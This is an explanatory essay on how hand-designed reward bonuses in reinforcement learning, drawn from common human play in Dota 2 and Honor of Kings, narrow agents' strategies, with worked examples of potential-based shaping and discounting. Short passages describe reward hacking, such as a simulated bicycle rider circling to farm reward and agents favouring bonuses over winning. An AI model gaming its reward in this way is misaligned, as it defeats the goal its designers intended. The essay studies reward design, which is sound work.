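# Reward functions built from common human play, and how they narrow the strategies of game-playing agents

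## The problem and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent plays a game many times, receives numerical rewards for what it did, and shifts its play towards whatever earned higher rewards. In large video games, the designers who choose these rewards seldom reward only victory. They add smaller rewards for things that good human players usually do, such as gathering gold, winning fights or keeping to one part of the map. These additions make learning faster, but they also build a human opinion about how to win into the agent's objective. An agent trained on them may end up with the strategy most skilled humans favour, or with one fixed strategy, even where a different one would win more often.

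In *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained agents to play the mobile game *Honor of Kings*. They rewarded the agents for gold, experience, kills, assists, damage, attacks on enemy buildings and victory, and used game experts' knowledge to sort these rewards into groups. In *Learning Diverse Policies in MOBA Games via Macro-Goals*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2021) wrote that such agents learn to gather resources first, then fight and push towards the enemy base, whatever the opponents do. They attributed this to reward designers following the most common human strategy, and said the agents therefore played in much the same way with every combination of characters.

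That diagnosis is plausible, but Du and colleagues did not test it directly. Their more varied agent kept the old bonuses and added goals taken from expert matches. Their paper reports no run in which the agent earned nothing for gold and kills.

### Two kinds of game

*Honor of Kings* and *Dota 2* are arena games, or multiplayer online battle arenas (MOBAs). Two teams of five start from bases at opposite ends of a map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Three lanes connect the bases, and the ground between the lanes is called the jungle. Towers guard the lanes, and computer-controlled soldiers march down them throughout the game. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing these soldiers, neutral monsters in the jungle, and enemy heroes. Gold buys equipment, so a team that collects more gold fights better later. A team wins only by destroying the final building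 in the other team's base, so it can trail in gold and kills and still win.

Much of the strategy is deciding which player collects which resources. In *Honor of Kings*, according to Du and colleagues, human teams most often send a marksman, a mage, and a warrior or tank to one lane each, while an assassin takes the jungle and a supporter roams to help the others without collecting any resources. This is a *prevailing strategy*, the most common way of playing among skilled humans at a given time. Players call it the "meta". The rules do not require it, and it changes over the years.

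In a real-time strategy game such as *StarCraft II*, each player runs an economy and an army instead of controlling a single hero. A player can spend income on workers, which bring in more income later, or on soldiers, which can attack now. The order of these purchases is called the *build order*. Each player sees only the ground near their own units, so they can't see the opponent's build order unless they send a unit to look, which is called *scouting*.

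The browser game *Generals.io* has a small version of the same dilemma. According to Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, capturing a neutral castle takes 40 to 50 units, and the castle then produces one unit every second turn, so it takes 80 to 100 turns to recover the units spent. If the opponent attacks before then, the player must defend with a weakened army, but an opponent who is busy expanding does not exploit that weakness. Whether the castle is worth capturing therefore depends on what the opponent is doing, which the player cannot see and must guess from a public scoreboard of land and army totals.

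### Rewards, returns and opponents

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. With an enemy hero close and its own health low, a *Dota 2* policy might retreat with probability 0.7 and attack with probability 0.3. A *reward function* is the rule that gives the agent a number at each step, say a small positive number for each coin. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

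G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward. If γ were 0.5 and a tower fell three steps from now, its reward would count for a quarter.

Discount factors used in practice are much closer to 1, but real games are long. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training OpenAI Five, its team of five neural networks that plays *Dota 2*. This lengthened the half-life of a future reward from 46 seconds to five minutes. Even at the higher value, a win at the end of a typical 45-minute game therefore counts at the first decision for only about a quarter of one per cent of its full value. Unless the reward for winning is very large, nearer events dominate the return in the opening.

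A *win-only reward*, which papers call a sparse reward, comes only at the end of the game. In *Generals.io*, Straka and colleagues give +1 to the winner, −1 to the loser, and nothing before that. Because board games are short, a designer can also drop the discounting. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the discount factor γ to 1, so the result enters the return in full. A *shaped reward* adds bonuses and penalties for events before the end, such as a bonus for each tower that falls.

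Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise against such bonuses in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook. They argue that a chess agent should earn reward only for winning, because a designer should use the reward to specify the goal, not how to reach it. Designers of agents for large video games know this advice but mostly depart from it, because a single reward at the end of a long game carries very little information about which decisions mattered. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) estimate that a *Dota 2* game involves about 20,000 decisions, compared with roughly 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. A losing team receives the same −1 for a sound defence in minute ten as for the blunder in minute forty, and only averaging over a great many games can separate the two.

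Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A bonus for gold eases the problem because it arrives moments after the action that earned it. Berner and colleagues therefore rewarded events that human players "generally agree to be good", and they judged these extra rewards important for successful training. Potential-based shaping avoids some of the risk by making each bonus the change in a score assigned to the game state, so that the bonuses cancel over a whole game, but they followed this method only loosely and do not claim its guarantees. An untrained agent may also hardly ever win. Straka and colleagues found that in full-size *Generals.io*, a random policy so rarely finds the opponent's base that training on wins alone cannot get started, so they had to begin with the two bases close together.

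Training opponents usually come from *self-play*, in which the agent plays against current or past copies of itself. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Self-play adds no human habits, so human convention has to come from something the designers wrote. The reward is an obvious candidate, but OpenAI also scripted which items the heroes bought.

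Competitive training ought to arrive at an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by being the only one to change. Suppose that in some strategy game an early attack beats greedy expansion, expansion beats cautious defence, and defence beats the early attack. A player who always picks the same one loses to anyone who notices, so at equilibrium each player would have to mix all three unpredictably. A policy's *exploitability* is how much an opponent who knows it can gain by playing the best reply. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) grades pairs of policies in a similar way, by measuring the gap that results when each faces its best reply.

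### Three failures that look alike

An agent may copy the human strategy, have only one strategy (human or not), or fail to find a strategy stronger than its own. These problems can be hard to tell apart by watching the agent play, and an agent can easily have all three, but each needs its own evidence.

Resemblance to human play is weak evidence of copying, since humans and the agent may each have found the tactic because it works. OpenAI Five learned to give up its own safe lane to control the enemy's, which OpenAI described as the prevailing tactic among professionals. But it departed from current human play by giving early gold and experience to support heroes, who usually get less of both in human teams.

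Agents can learn a human technique without being rewarded for it. OpenAI used a special reward to teach a one-against-one agent creep blocking, which means standing in front of one's own soldiers to slow them down. A two-against-two model later learned creep blocking without that reward. Showing that a bonus caused an agent to copy human play therefore requires comparing two training runs, identical except for the bonus, with records of human play. Berner and colleagues say only that their agent's style was "likely influenced" by the shaped reward, and they call that style difficult to analyse rigorously.

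It is easier to establish whether an agent has only one strategy, by changing the opponent or the line-up of heroes and seeing whether its play changes. Du and colleagues recorded where heroes went and what they collected, and measured how distinctly the records grouped by line-up. On their index, where lower values mean more distinct groups, human players scored 1.45 and the standard agent 10.72. This is good evidence that the agent plays much the same way across line-ups, but it doesn't show why, and human-derived bonuses are only one possible cause.

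Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained a *Generals.io* agent to imitate expert replays and then let it improve through self-play without bonuses. It settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. When they added potential-based bonuses, the agent played more resourcefully and beat the earlier version in 71.9% of games. In this case, the bonuses helped make the agent's play less narrow. Relying on a single strategy is also not always a fault, because if one strategy beats all the others, an agent should use it every time.

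The claim that an agent misses something stronger is the hardest to support, because somebody has to produce the stronger strategy and show that it wins more. Finding a strategy that beats the agent is not enough. Du and colleagues report that one team beat OpenAI Five nine times with the same plan, avoiding fights and pushing the outer lanes so that the agents had to defend. This shows that OpenAI Five was exploitable, but not whether the plan would do well against other opponents. Similarly, cautious defence beats the early attack without being the best strategy overall.

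Their own experiment comes closer. They picked line-ups that suit an unusual strategy. In one, a supporter replaces the mage so that a powerful marksman can collect from two lanes. In another, a strong assassin raids the monsters on the enemy's side during the first two minutes. With these line-ups, the more varied agent rated 312 and 560 points above the standard agent on the Elo scale, which turns head-to-head results into a single number. Such leads usually correspond to winning about 86% and 96% of games. The varied agent took its goals from expert matches, so it is fair to say that the standard agent learned the prevailing human strategy and missed less common human ones. The experiment does not show what other strategies might exist beyond these.

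### Why it is not ordinary reward hacking

Researchers usually use "reward hacking" to mean that an agent scores points without doing well at the thing the points were meant to encourage. Sutton and Barto worry, for example, that a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even at the cost of the game. This fault is serious but easy to detect by comparing reward with win rate, since the reward goes up and the win rate does not.

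Agents that learn the prevailing strategy pass that check. Ye and colleagues' *Honor of Kings* agent won 97.7% of 642,047 matches against players of the game's highest rank. OpenAI Five beat the *Dota 2* world champions and then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although Berner and colleagues counted the many games that human teams abandoned as wins.

A win rate against humans can reveal little about how two agents differ. In April 2021, Du and colleagues had *Honor of Kings* players face either a standard agent or a varied one over about 100,000 matches. The standard agent won 97.77% and the varied agent 97.81%, yet the same two designs were hundreds of Elo points apart with the unusual line-ups. The similar win rates must be partly a ceiling effect, since an agent that already wins nearly every match has little room to show an improvement. The opponents are probably another reason. Most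 human teams play the prevailing strategy, so they seldom create situations in which another strategy would work better, and an agent that fights very precisely can beat them with a middling plan.

Watching the games does not help much either, because an arena team that gathers gold, groups up and pushes down a lane looks like a good team, especially to the people who chose the bonuses. A fault is easier to see in a chess program that gives up a won position to take a pawn.

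## How common human play gets written into a reward

Berner and colleagues built OpenAI Five's reward function once, at the start of the project, based on team members' familiarity with *Dota 2* as players. They made only minor tweaks afterwards, when new versions of the game came out. They also published every item in the function with its value, so readers can see where opinions about good play entered.

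### Which events count, and what each is worth

Winning earned every hero on the team 5 points. A hero also earned 0.006 points for each unit of gold and 0.002 for each unit of experience, and lost 1 point for dying. When the team destroyed a tower, each hero earned between 2.25 and 4.5 points. A barracks, whose loss makes the attackers' soldiers stronger, was worth 6. Picking up the Aegis, an item that revives its holder once, was worth as much as winning, 5 points.

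The details of the reward contain further judgements. Two-thirds of a building's reward arrived gradually as the building lost health, so a team earned some reward for damaging a tower even if it never destroyed it. A hero also kept the reward for gold after losing the gold. Strict potential-based shaping, with the hero's current gold as the score, would have taken that reward back.

A hero lost 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero and 0.16 for a last hit, the blow that kills a soldier and earns its gold. Kills and last hits already bring gold and experience, and the designers thought the combined reward was too high, so they subtracted part of it without meaning to discourage either act. A last hit still earned about 0.4 points overall.

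The reward for health followed a curve. If x is a hero's health as a fraction of its maximum, that health was worth

2 × (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

points. Falling from full health to nine-tenths cost a hero 0.10 points, while falling from one-tenth to nothing cost 0.44, plus the point for dying. Berner and colleagues set this curve once and never tuned it. It matches a human habit, since players are often cautious when their hero is weak. Yet the trained agent was less cautious than people are, and seemed to judge finely when a weakened hero should still attack. So a bonus that leans towards a human habit does not always produce the habit, because the agent weighs it against everything else it can earn.

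The list has no item for seeing more of the map, although good teams work hard at that. An agent could still learn to scout, but only if scouting led to gold, kills, buildings or wins often enough during training to reinforce it.

### Who receives the reward, and when

A team of five raises a question that a single player never faces: if one hero kills a soldier, should the other four earn anything? OpenAI's answer was a setting called *team spirit*, written τ. If hero *i* earned ρᵢ from the list, and the average over the five heroes was ρ̄, then the hero's reward became

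rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

If one hero earns 1 point and its four teammates earn nothing, the team average is 0.2. With τ at 0.3, the first hero receives 0.76 and each of the others receives 0.06. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.2.

Berner and colleagues wanted heroes to share rewards fully by the end of training, because the team wins or loses together. But sharing makes it harder to learn which of a hero's actions led to the reward, so they started τ, the degree of sharing, at 0.3 and raised it to 1 during training. In small test runs, no sharing worked best at the very start, but moderate sharing soon did better.

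At full team spirit, the heroes share all rewards, so the gold bonus is the same whichever hero collects the gold. Human teams concentrate resources in their strongest heroes, and OpenAI Five came to do the same. Since the gold bonus didn't favor this at full team spirit, the agent more likely learned it because well-equipped strong heroes win fights and games.

The designers also subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. Holding every enemy back by 100 gold was worth as much as collecting 100 gold, so the agent learned to increase its lead over the other team instead of its own total.

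Finally, the values shrank as the game went on. Heroes grow so powerful that late fights produce far more gold and experience than early ones, and without a correction the training would have concentrated on the end of the game. Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. A tower worth 3 points at the start was worth 1.8 after ten minutes and about 0.65 after thirty.

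The list's ranking of a barracks above victory holds only for the first three and a half minutes, when no team could destroy one. Winning was worth as much to a hero as 833 gold at the start of the game and about 6,400 gold by the fortieth minute.

### How the design spread to Honor of Kings

In *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained agents at Tencent, which publishes *Honor of Kings*, to play the game's one-against-one mode. They write that OpenAI Five's reward inspired theirs. They worked from a description OpenAI published in 2018 and gave future rewards the same half-life OpenAI had started with. They used the same reward for every hero, although they note that different heroes call for completely different play.

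Tencent's five-against-five agent followed in 2020. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* sorts its rewards into five groups: farming (gathering resources), kills and deaths, damage, pushing (attacking buildings), and winning. The main values of the three designs are these:

| Event | OpenAI Five, *Dota 2* | *Honor of Kings*, one against one | *Honor of Kings*, five against five |
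|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | no separate item | 2.5 |
| Each unit of gold | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Each unit of experience | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Own death | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Own health | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Enemy buildings | 2.25 to 6 each | 10, for the health of towers and base | 1, for attacking towers or base |

Gold is not equivalent in the two games, so the values are best compared within each column. Tencent's developers adapted OpenAI's rewards. In the one-against-one design, a last hit earned an extra 0.5 points, where OpenAI had subtracted 0.16. The five-against-five design dropped the negative correction for kills and gave a full point for each one, on top of the gold and experience that a kill brings. But the choice of events to reward hardly changed, so one group of *Dota 2* players' idea of what deserves a reward was applied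 to another game, where one-against-one matches lasted about seven minutes instead of forty-five.

The 2020 agent seldom assigned heroes to the three lanes the way human teams usually do. A professional coach called its way of sharing resources "a bit weird but effective" and noticed that some marksmen did well in the middle lane, where human teams usually put the mage.

This seems to conflict with the explanation by Du and colleagues, who blamed human-derived rewards for agents that always play the prevailing strategy. Both accounts can be right if the bonuses fixed the general plan but left the details open. A gold bonus encourages a team to gather gold early, but it does not specify which hero should stand in which lane. The agent could invent a new opening and still gather first and fight later in every match.

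### Human convention outside the reward

Designers also put human habits into parts of the system other than the reward, which makes it hard to know whether the reward caused an agent's narrow play. In matches, OpenAI Five's heroes bought their main items and improved their abilities in fixed orders. Berner and colleagues thank Michael Cohen (Tortedelini) for guides and builds, the players' word for such orders. During training, they varied the shopping lists by randomly deleting items and inserting others that human players usually buy for the same hero. This was the only part of the system that used data from human games.

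Another script chose which heroes should buy items that serve the whole team, such as wards, which reveal part of the map. It chose the heroes it predicted would finish the game with the least wealth, because human teams traditionally give them this job.

Suppose a support hero would win more games if its team gave it plenty of gold. The agent could discover this only if the hero spent the gold on equipment for fighting. If a script buys a support's usual items instead, the extra gold does little good, and the team learns to send it elsewhere. Removing the gold bonus from the reward would not change this, though an observer might blame the bonus for the team's humanlike division of resources. Random changes to the shopping list help only a little because they seldom produce a complete alternative set of items. Berner and colleagues also expected teams with randomly chosen items to play worse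 than teams with the carefully crafted list.

Developers also filter the actions that an agent may consider. OpenAI Five's filters checked, for example, whether an ability had recharged and whether a valid target was nearby. Ye and colleagues built a similar *action mask* from experienced players' knowledge. Most of the mask only enforced the game's rules, such as not walking into obstacles. But it also included restrictions for particular heroes and items, and these restrictions could easily reflect opinions about good play.

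In a test with one marksman hero, adding the mask cut training from 80 hours to 65. The resulting agent was about as strong as the one trained without the mask, winning 50.5% of games against it. The test does not show whether the two agents played differently.

In the first stage of Tencent's five-against-five training, the developers trained separate agents on fixed line-ups. They chose evenly matched line-ups using win rates that could come from human players' games. A line-up that loses when humans play it, but would win with an unfamiliar strategy, could therefore be excluded from this stage. The last stage used random line-ups, so the agent was not permanently limited to the ones humans favour.

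### Signs of winning and causes of winning

Gold accompanies winning both because it buys equipment that wins fights and because a team that is already winning can gather it safely over more of the map. A designer who draws on experience of human matches sees these two effects combined. In most of those matches, both teams play the prevailing strategy, so the designer learns how much a lead in gold matters to teams that plan to win by fighting, but much less about how it matters to a team that gives up gold to take towers.

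The same confusion is common outside games. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train driving agents. In 13, the reward clearly included bonuses or penalties for a way of driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. Good drivers usually do both. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

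In a racing video game with 13 trained cars, the reward favoured the centre of the track. The developers acknowledged that this was part of the reason the cars did not find the best line. Racing drivers use the full width of the road, so keeping to the centre, a habit that suits ordinary traffic, slowed the cars down.

Habits may also reflect what people find difficult. A human *Dota 2* player has to click around the map to see other areas, and five players must tell each other their plans. Keeping each hero in one area makes both jobs easier. OpenAI Five received all the visible information at every step, and five copies of one network controlled its heroes. It moved them across the map much more often than human teams do. It also used items and powerful abilities more readily, while people tend to save them for a better opportunity. Human limits plausibly explain these differences, though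 Berner and colleagues did not test this. If they do, a reward for keeping heroes in one area would make an agent work around limits it doesn't have.

Faster action is a less likely explanation, at least in *Honor of Kings*, where Tencent's 2020 agent averaged 80.5 actions a minute and top players averaged 80.3.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that people write a reward with particular training situations in mind and check that it leads to the right behaviour there. They propose treating the written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants. For an arena game, the designer probably has in mind an ordinary match with an ordinary line-up. A bonus that works well there may be wrong for a team with two heroes who need a lot of gold and nobody who can start a fight.

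### Tuning until the play looks right

OpenAI's claim to have written the reward once is unusual. Knox and colleagues heard from the teams behind eight of the driving publications, and all eight had designed their rewards by trial and error. Each team trained an agent, watched it, changed the reward and trained again until they were satisfied. OpenAI did some of this too. After watching its agents crowd together, it added a penalty for leaving an assigned lane.

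In a game, familiar play already looks good to the people watching, so under this procedure they may correct only strange play, even when it is effective.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. The experts chose the reward, the learning algorithm and its settings.

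Food lies in one corner of the grid and water in another. At each step, the agent can move, eat or drink. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Even here, 53% of the experts wrote rewards that failed to encode the task, so maximizing reward was not the best way to stay fed. Booth and colleagues found that experts tended to score each situation by how good it seemed, but the algorithm adds up those scores over time.

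Sensible grades can still reward the wrong behavior. Suppose a designer gives an agent 1 point a step for being fed, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being hungry and thirsty. The order is reasonable, but if food and water are six steps apart, an agent that travels between them averages less than 0.7 points a step because it spends so much time walking. An agent that stands by the water and keeps drinking averages more than 0.7, even though it never eats.

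The values in Tencent's five-against-five reward raise the same concern. Winning earned 2.5 points and each unit of gold earned 0.005, so a win was worth 500 gold. In one-against-one matches against professionals, Ye and colleagues' agents collected between 850 and 970 gold a minute. If the five-against-five agents collected even half as much, they would have earned as much reward from little more than a minute of gathering gold as from winning. This comparison is only rough, because the training system also weighted the five groups of rewards. Still, a designer who gives gold a small positive value can easily overlook how often the agent will collect it.

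Booth and colleagues found a second problem, *overfitting*. A reward is overfit when it works well with the algorithm and settings used to design it, but worse than some other reward across a wider range of algorithms and settings. They found that 68% of the experts' rewards were overfit. In separate experiments, they compared 5,196 possible rewards while varying the discount factor, the learning rate and the algorithm. Some rewards that did well under one setting did badly under another, and the rankings under different settings were largely uncorrelated.

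OpenAI kept nearly the same bonuses while lengthening the agent's time horizon, a measure of how far ahead rewards count, from one minute to fourteen. Values that suit a short horizon may not suit a long one. But Berner and colleagues found that longer horizons improved their agent, at least up to somewhere between six and twelve minutes, and a tiny grid is weak evidence about *Dota 2*. Still, the grid results mean that a reward's success in one training run doesn't prove its values are right.

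### Checking a reward before training

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks a designer can make on paper. Four cover definite faults: bonuses for behaviour that are not guaranteed to be harmless, preferences that contradict what people agree on, too much tolerance for risk, and loopholes an agent can exploit. The other four cover warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

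The check on preferences is the simplest. The designer imagines two outcomes, one clearly better than the other, and adds up the reward for each. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine driving rewards they could test gave the crash the higher total.

OpenAI Five's reward can be tested in a similar way, using only the items for winning and for gold and, like Knox and colleagues, ignoring discounting. In a 40-minute game, a team that wins with less gold than its opponents gets the same total reward as a team that loses with more gold when the gap is about 2,000 per hero, or nearly 10,000 for the team, assuming it builds up evenly. The reward correctly favours the winning team if the gap is smaller, but favours the losing team if it is larger. It therefore ranks most games correctly but fails when a team wins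 from far behind in gold, as a team with an unconventional strategy might well do.

Knox and colleagues also recommend reporting the shaped reward and the true reward separately. A single accidental discovery at OpenAI shows how the two can differ. While repairing a failed update, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero raised its win rate to about 55% against the unmodified version. The shaped reward stayed roughly the same, and Berner and colleagues believe this is why training had not found the improvement.

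More recently, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a score for how closely a reward's ranking of sets of behaviour matches a person's preferences. The paper warns that the score may mislead if the person's stated preferences do not reflect their true beliefs. In games, the score can also mislead when the person states their beliefs sincerely. An expert who thinks that a team should gather gold before fighting will prefer matches played that way, and a reward with the same bias will get a high score.

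## How bonus rewards change which strategy is best

Suppose an arena game has two workable plans, with made-up numbers for each. The conventional plan is to gather gold and then fight. It wins 55% of games and collects 6 points of bonuses in an average game. The alternative gives up gold to attack towers. It wins 65% of games but collects only 3 points of bonuses. A win earns 5 points, a loss earns nothing, and the designer multiplies all the bonuses by a weight w. Without discounting, the expected returns are

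conventional plan: 0.55 × 5 + 6w = 2.75 + 6w

alternative plan: 0.65 × 5 + 3w = 3.25 + 3w

When w is 0, the alternative correctly leads by half a point. Raising w adds twice as much to the conventional plan's return as to the alternative's, so the conventional plan takes the lead once w exceeds 1/6. At w = 1 it leads by 8.75 to 6.25, and an agent that maximises its return will choose it and win ten fewer games in every hundred.

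The agent gains nothing by mixing the plans. If it follows the alternative in some fraction of its games, its expected return changes linearly with that fraction, so the best fraction is either none or all. If a designer raises w from 0.16 to 0.17, the best strategy switches entirely from one plan to the other. Raising w from 0.2 to 2 does not change it.

More generally, the largest safe weight is the reward for winning, times the difference in win rates, divided by the difference in bonuses. A bonus does no harm if the stronger plan collects at least as much of it. Otherwise the designer can shrink the bonuses or raise the reward for winning, which at w = 1 would have to exceed 30 points. But to calculate a safe value, the designer needs to know how often the alternative strategy wins, and can't know that before someone has found the strategy.

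### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of bonus that avoids this problem at any weight. The designer gives every game state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*. When the game moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. If Φ is proportional to a team's lead in gold, the team earns points as its lead grows and loses points as it shrinks.

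Over a game of n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The agent cannot affect Φ(s₀), because the game starts there. It can affect the final state, so the designer must set the potential to zero when the game ends. The bonuses then total −Φ(s₀) however the agent plays. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, credit this correction to a 2017 paper by Grześ, who worked it out for games that can end at different times and in different states.

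In the invented example, assume that the potential starts at zero and that there is no discounting. The conventional plan earns 6w points in bonuses, then loses 6w when the game ends and the potential drops to zero. The alternative earns 3w and loses 3w. Their returns are therefore 2.75 and 3.25 at every weight w. If the designer forgets to set the potential to zero at the end, both plans keep their bonuses, and the conventional plan again has the higher return when w is above 1/6.

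The γ in the formula is also needed for the discounted bonuses to sum to zero. Suppose γ = 0.9 in a three-step game where the potential rises from 0 to 6, stays at 6, and drops to 0 at the end. The bonuses are 5.4, −0.6 and −6, and their discounted total is 5.4 − 0.54 − 4.86 = 0. Without γ in the formula, the bonuses would be 6, 0 and −6, and the discounted total would be 1.14. The agent would then gain from raising the potential early, because discounting shrinks the later negative bonus.

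A mismatch in γ may not matter much in practice. In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained agents to move items around a simulated factory. In most experiments they used a γ of 1 in the bonuses and 0.95 in the learning algorithm, which voids the guarantee. They matched the two values in another experiment and judged the effect of the mismatch negligible, at least in their case.

Bonuses that add up to the same total can still help an agent learn, because they arrive soon after the actions that earned them, while the repayment comes much later. From any state s, the bonuses lower the best return the agent can expect by Φ(s) whichever action it takes next, so the ranking of its actions stays the same. Forbes and colleagues note that the 1999 paper suggested using a state's true value as its potential, and that this sped up learning in a small grid world.

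Q-learning is a method in which the agent keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state and corrects it with experience. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based bonuses makes the same corrections as an agent without them whose estimates start out higher by the potential Φ(s). A designer who builds the potential from human opinion therefore changes only the agent's initial estimates, which experience can correct. An ordinary bonus for gold remains part of the objective for as long as the designer keeps it.

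*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves the converse. Any bonus that is not potential-based can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Forbes and colleagues recall a simulated bicycle rider that earned reward for moving towards a goal. It rode in small circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal. A potential-based bonus would have subtracted reward whenever the rider moved away from the goal. The effect of rewarding gold in an arena game has the same cause, since the agent gains reward that is never subtracted later.

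Designers can keep a useful bonus that lacks the right form by converting it. Forbes and colleagues give methods for converting a wide class of bonuses, including ones that depend on the whole history of training. In two small test environments, the converted bonuses kept agents from settling on worse policies and sometimes sped up training. Such conversions are easy to get wrong. Other researchers published one in 2015, and a later proof showed that it protected the first decision of a game but could spoil later ones.

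### Why OpenAI Five's bonuses do not cancel

Berner and colleagues write that the guarantees of potential-based shaping "do not apply here", but they do not explain why. Their reward table contains several reasons. Heroes keep the reward for gold after they spend or lose it, and no final step subtracts it. A hero that dies loses a point and never recovers it. A hero outside its assigned lane loses 0.15 points a second, so two heroes that reach the same place at the same moment by different routes can have different totals. A potential that depends only on the current position could not produce that difference.

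The reward for health comes closer, since a hero loses points when hurt and regains them when healed. But the designers shrank every bonus as the game went on, so a hero that loses health at the start and recovers it ten minutes later gets back only 60% of the points. They could have avoided this by shrinking the potential instead of the bonus. Early proofs assumed that a state's potential never changes, but *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the result to potentials that change over time.

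Sharing rewards among teammates and subtracting the enemies' average do not cause the problem, because an average of potential-based bonuses is itself potential-based, and so is the difference between two such averages. If OpenAI's bonuses had cancelled for each hero, they would still have cancelled after both steps.

An exact version would produce odd-looking rewards. Suppose a team holds a lead worth 12 points of potential when it destroys the enemy base. It would gain 5 points for winning and lose the 12, so its reward at the moment of victory would be −7. The total for the game would still be right, but the agent would have to learn to expect that large deduction. This may be one reason designers use a loose imitation of the method instead.

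### How discounting shrinks a win

The invented example left out discounting, which makes the problem worse in long games. Berner and colleagues describe discounting by a time horizon,

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions. A reward t seconds away counts for roughly e^(−t/H) of its full value, so one that is a whole horizon away counts for about 37%.

OpenAI Five's horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds during training. At 180 seconds, a win 20 minutes away counts for e^(−6.67), or about 0.0013, of its 5 points. This is 0.006 points, the same as one unit of gold collected at the start of the game. At 840 seconds, the same win is worth about 1.2 points, or 200 units of gold.

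The last column below gives the weight above which the weaker plan in the invented example looks better, assuming that both plans collect their bonuses near the start and win or lose 20 minutes later.

| Horizon | Value of a win 20 minutes away | Equivalent in gold at the start | Largest safe weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | 0.006 points | 1 | about 1/4,700 |
| 360 seconds | 0.18 points | 30 | about 1/170 |
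| 840 seconds | 1.2 points | 200 | about 1/25 |
| No discounting | 5 points | 833 | 1/6 |

These figures apply to the start of the game. The reward for winning counts for more as the end approaches and comes within the agent's horizon. Early on, though, an agent with a short horizon has almost no direct incentive to win. It is rewarded mainly for gold, kills and towers, and it plays to win only to the extent that pursuing them leads to a win.

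In *Dota 2*, the bonuses seem to guide agents toward winning play quite well. OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of its system. Rerun's horizon started at 180 seconds and never went beyond 360, yet it won over 98% of its games against the finished OpenAI Five. The two runs differed in other ways, so this result does not isolate the effect of the horizon. Both agents also learned from the same bonuses, so a match between them would not reveal a strategy that the bonuses had steered both away from.

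Berner and colleagues describe one case in which agents chose a worse strategy for short-term rewards. The agents crowded into a single lane, which earned more at first but less in the long term because the team lost the resources of the other lanes. This crowding prompted the lane penalty, but a later comparison suggested that the agents might not have needed it.

Discounting can also favour one strategy without any bonuses. At a horizon of 840 seconds, a win ten minutes later counts for about half as much, and at 180 seconds it counts for less than 4%. A slow strategy can therefore score lower than a quick one that wins less often. Potential-based bonuses do not correct this, since they preserve whichever strategy was best under the discounted reward.

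### Which equilibrium the players reach

When several agents learn at once, the best strategy for each depends on what the others do, so the question is whether bonuses change the game's equilibria. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proves that if every player's bonus is potential-based, the game with bonuses has exactly the same equilibria as the original. This holds for any number of players, whether or not their interests conflict, and each player may have its own potential. Bonuses of any other form may change the equilibria in some games.

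The reasoning resembles that for the single-player case. The bonuses lower a player's return from a given state by the same amount whatever policy it follows, so a player that had nothing to gain from changing its policy still has nothing to gain.

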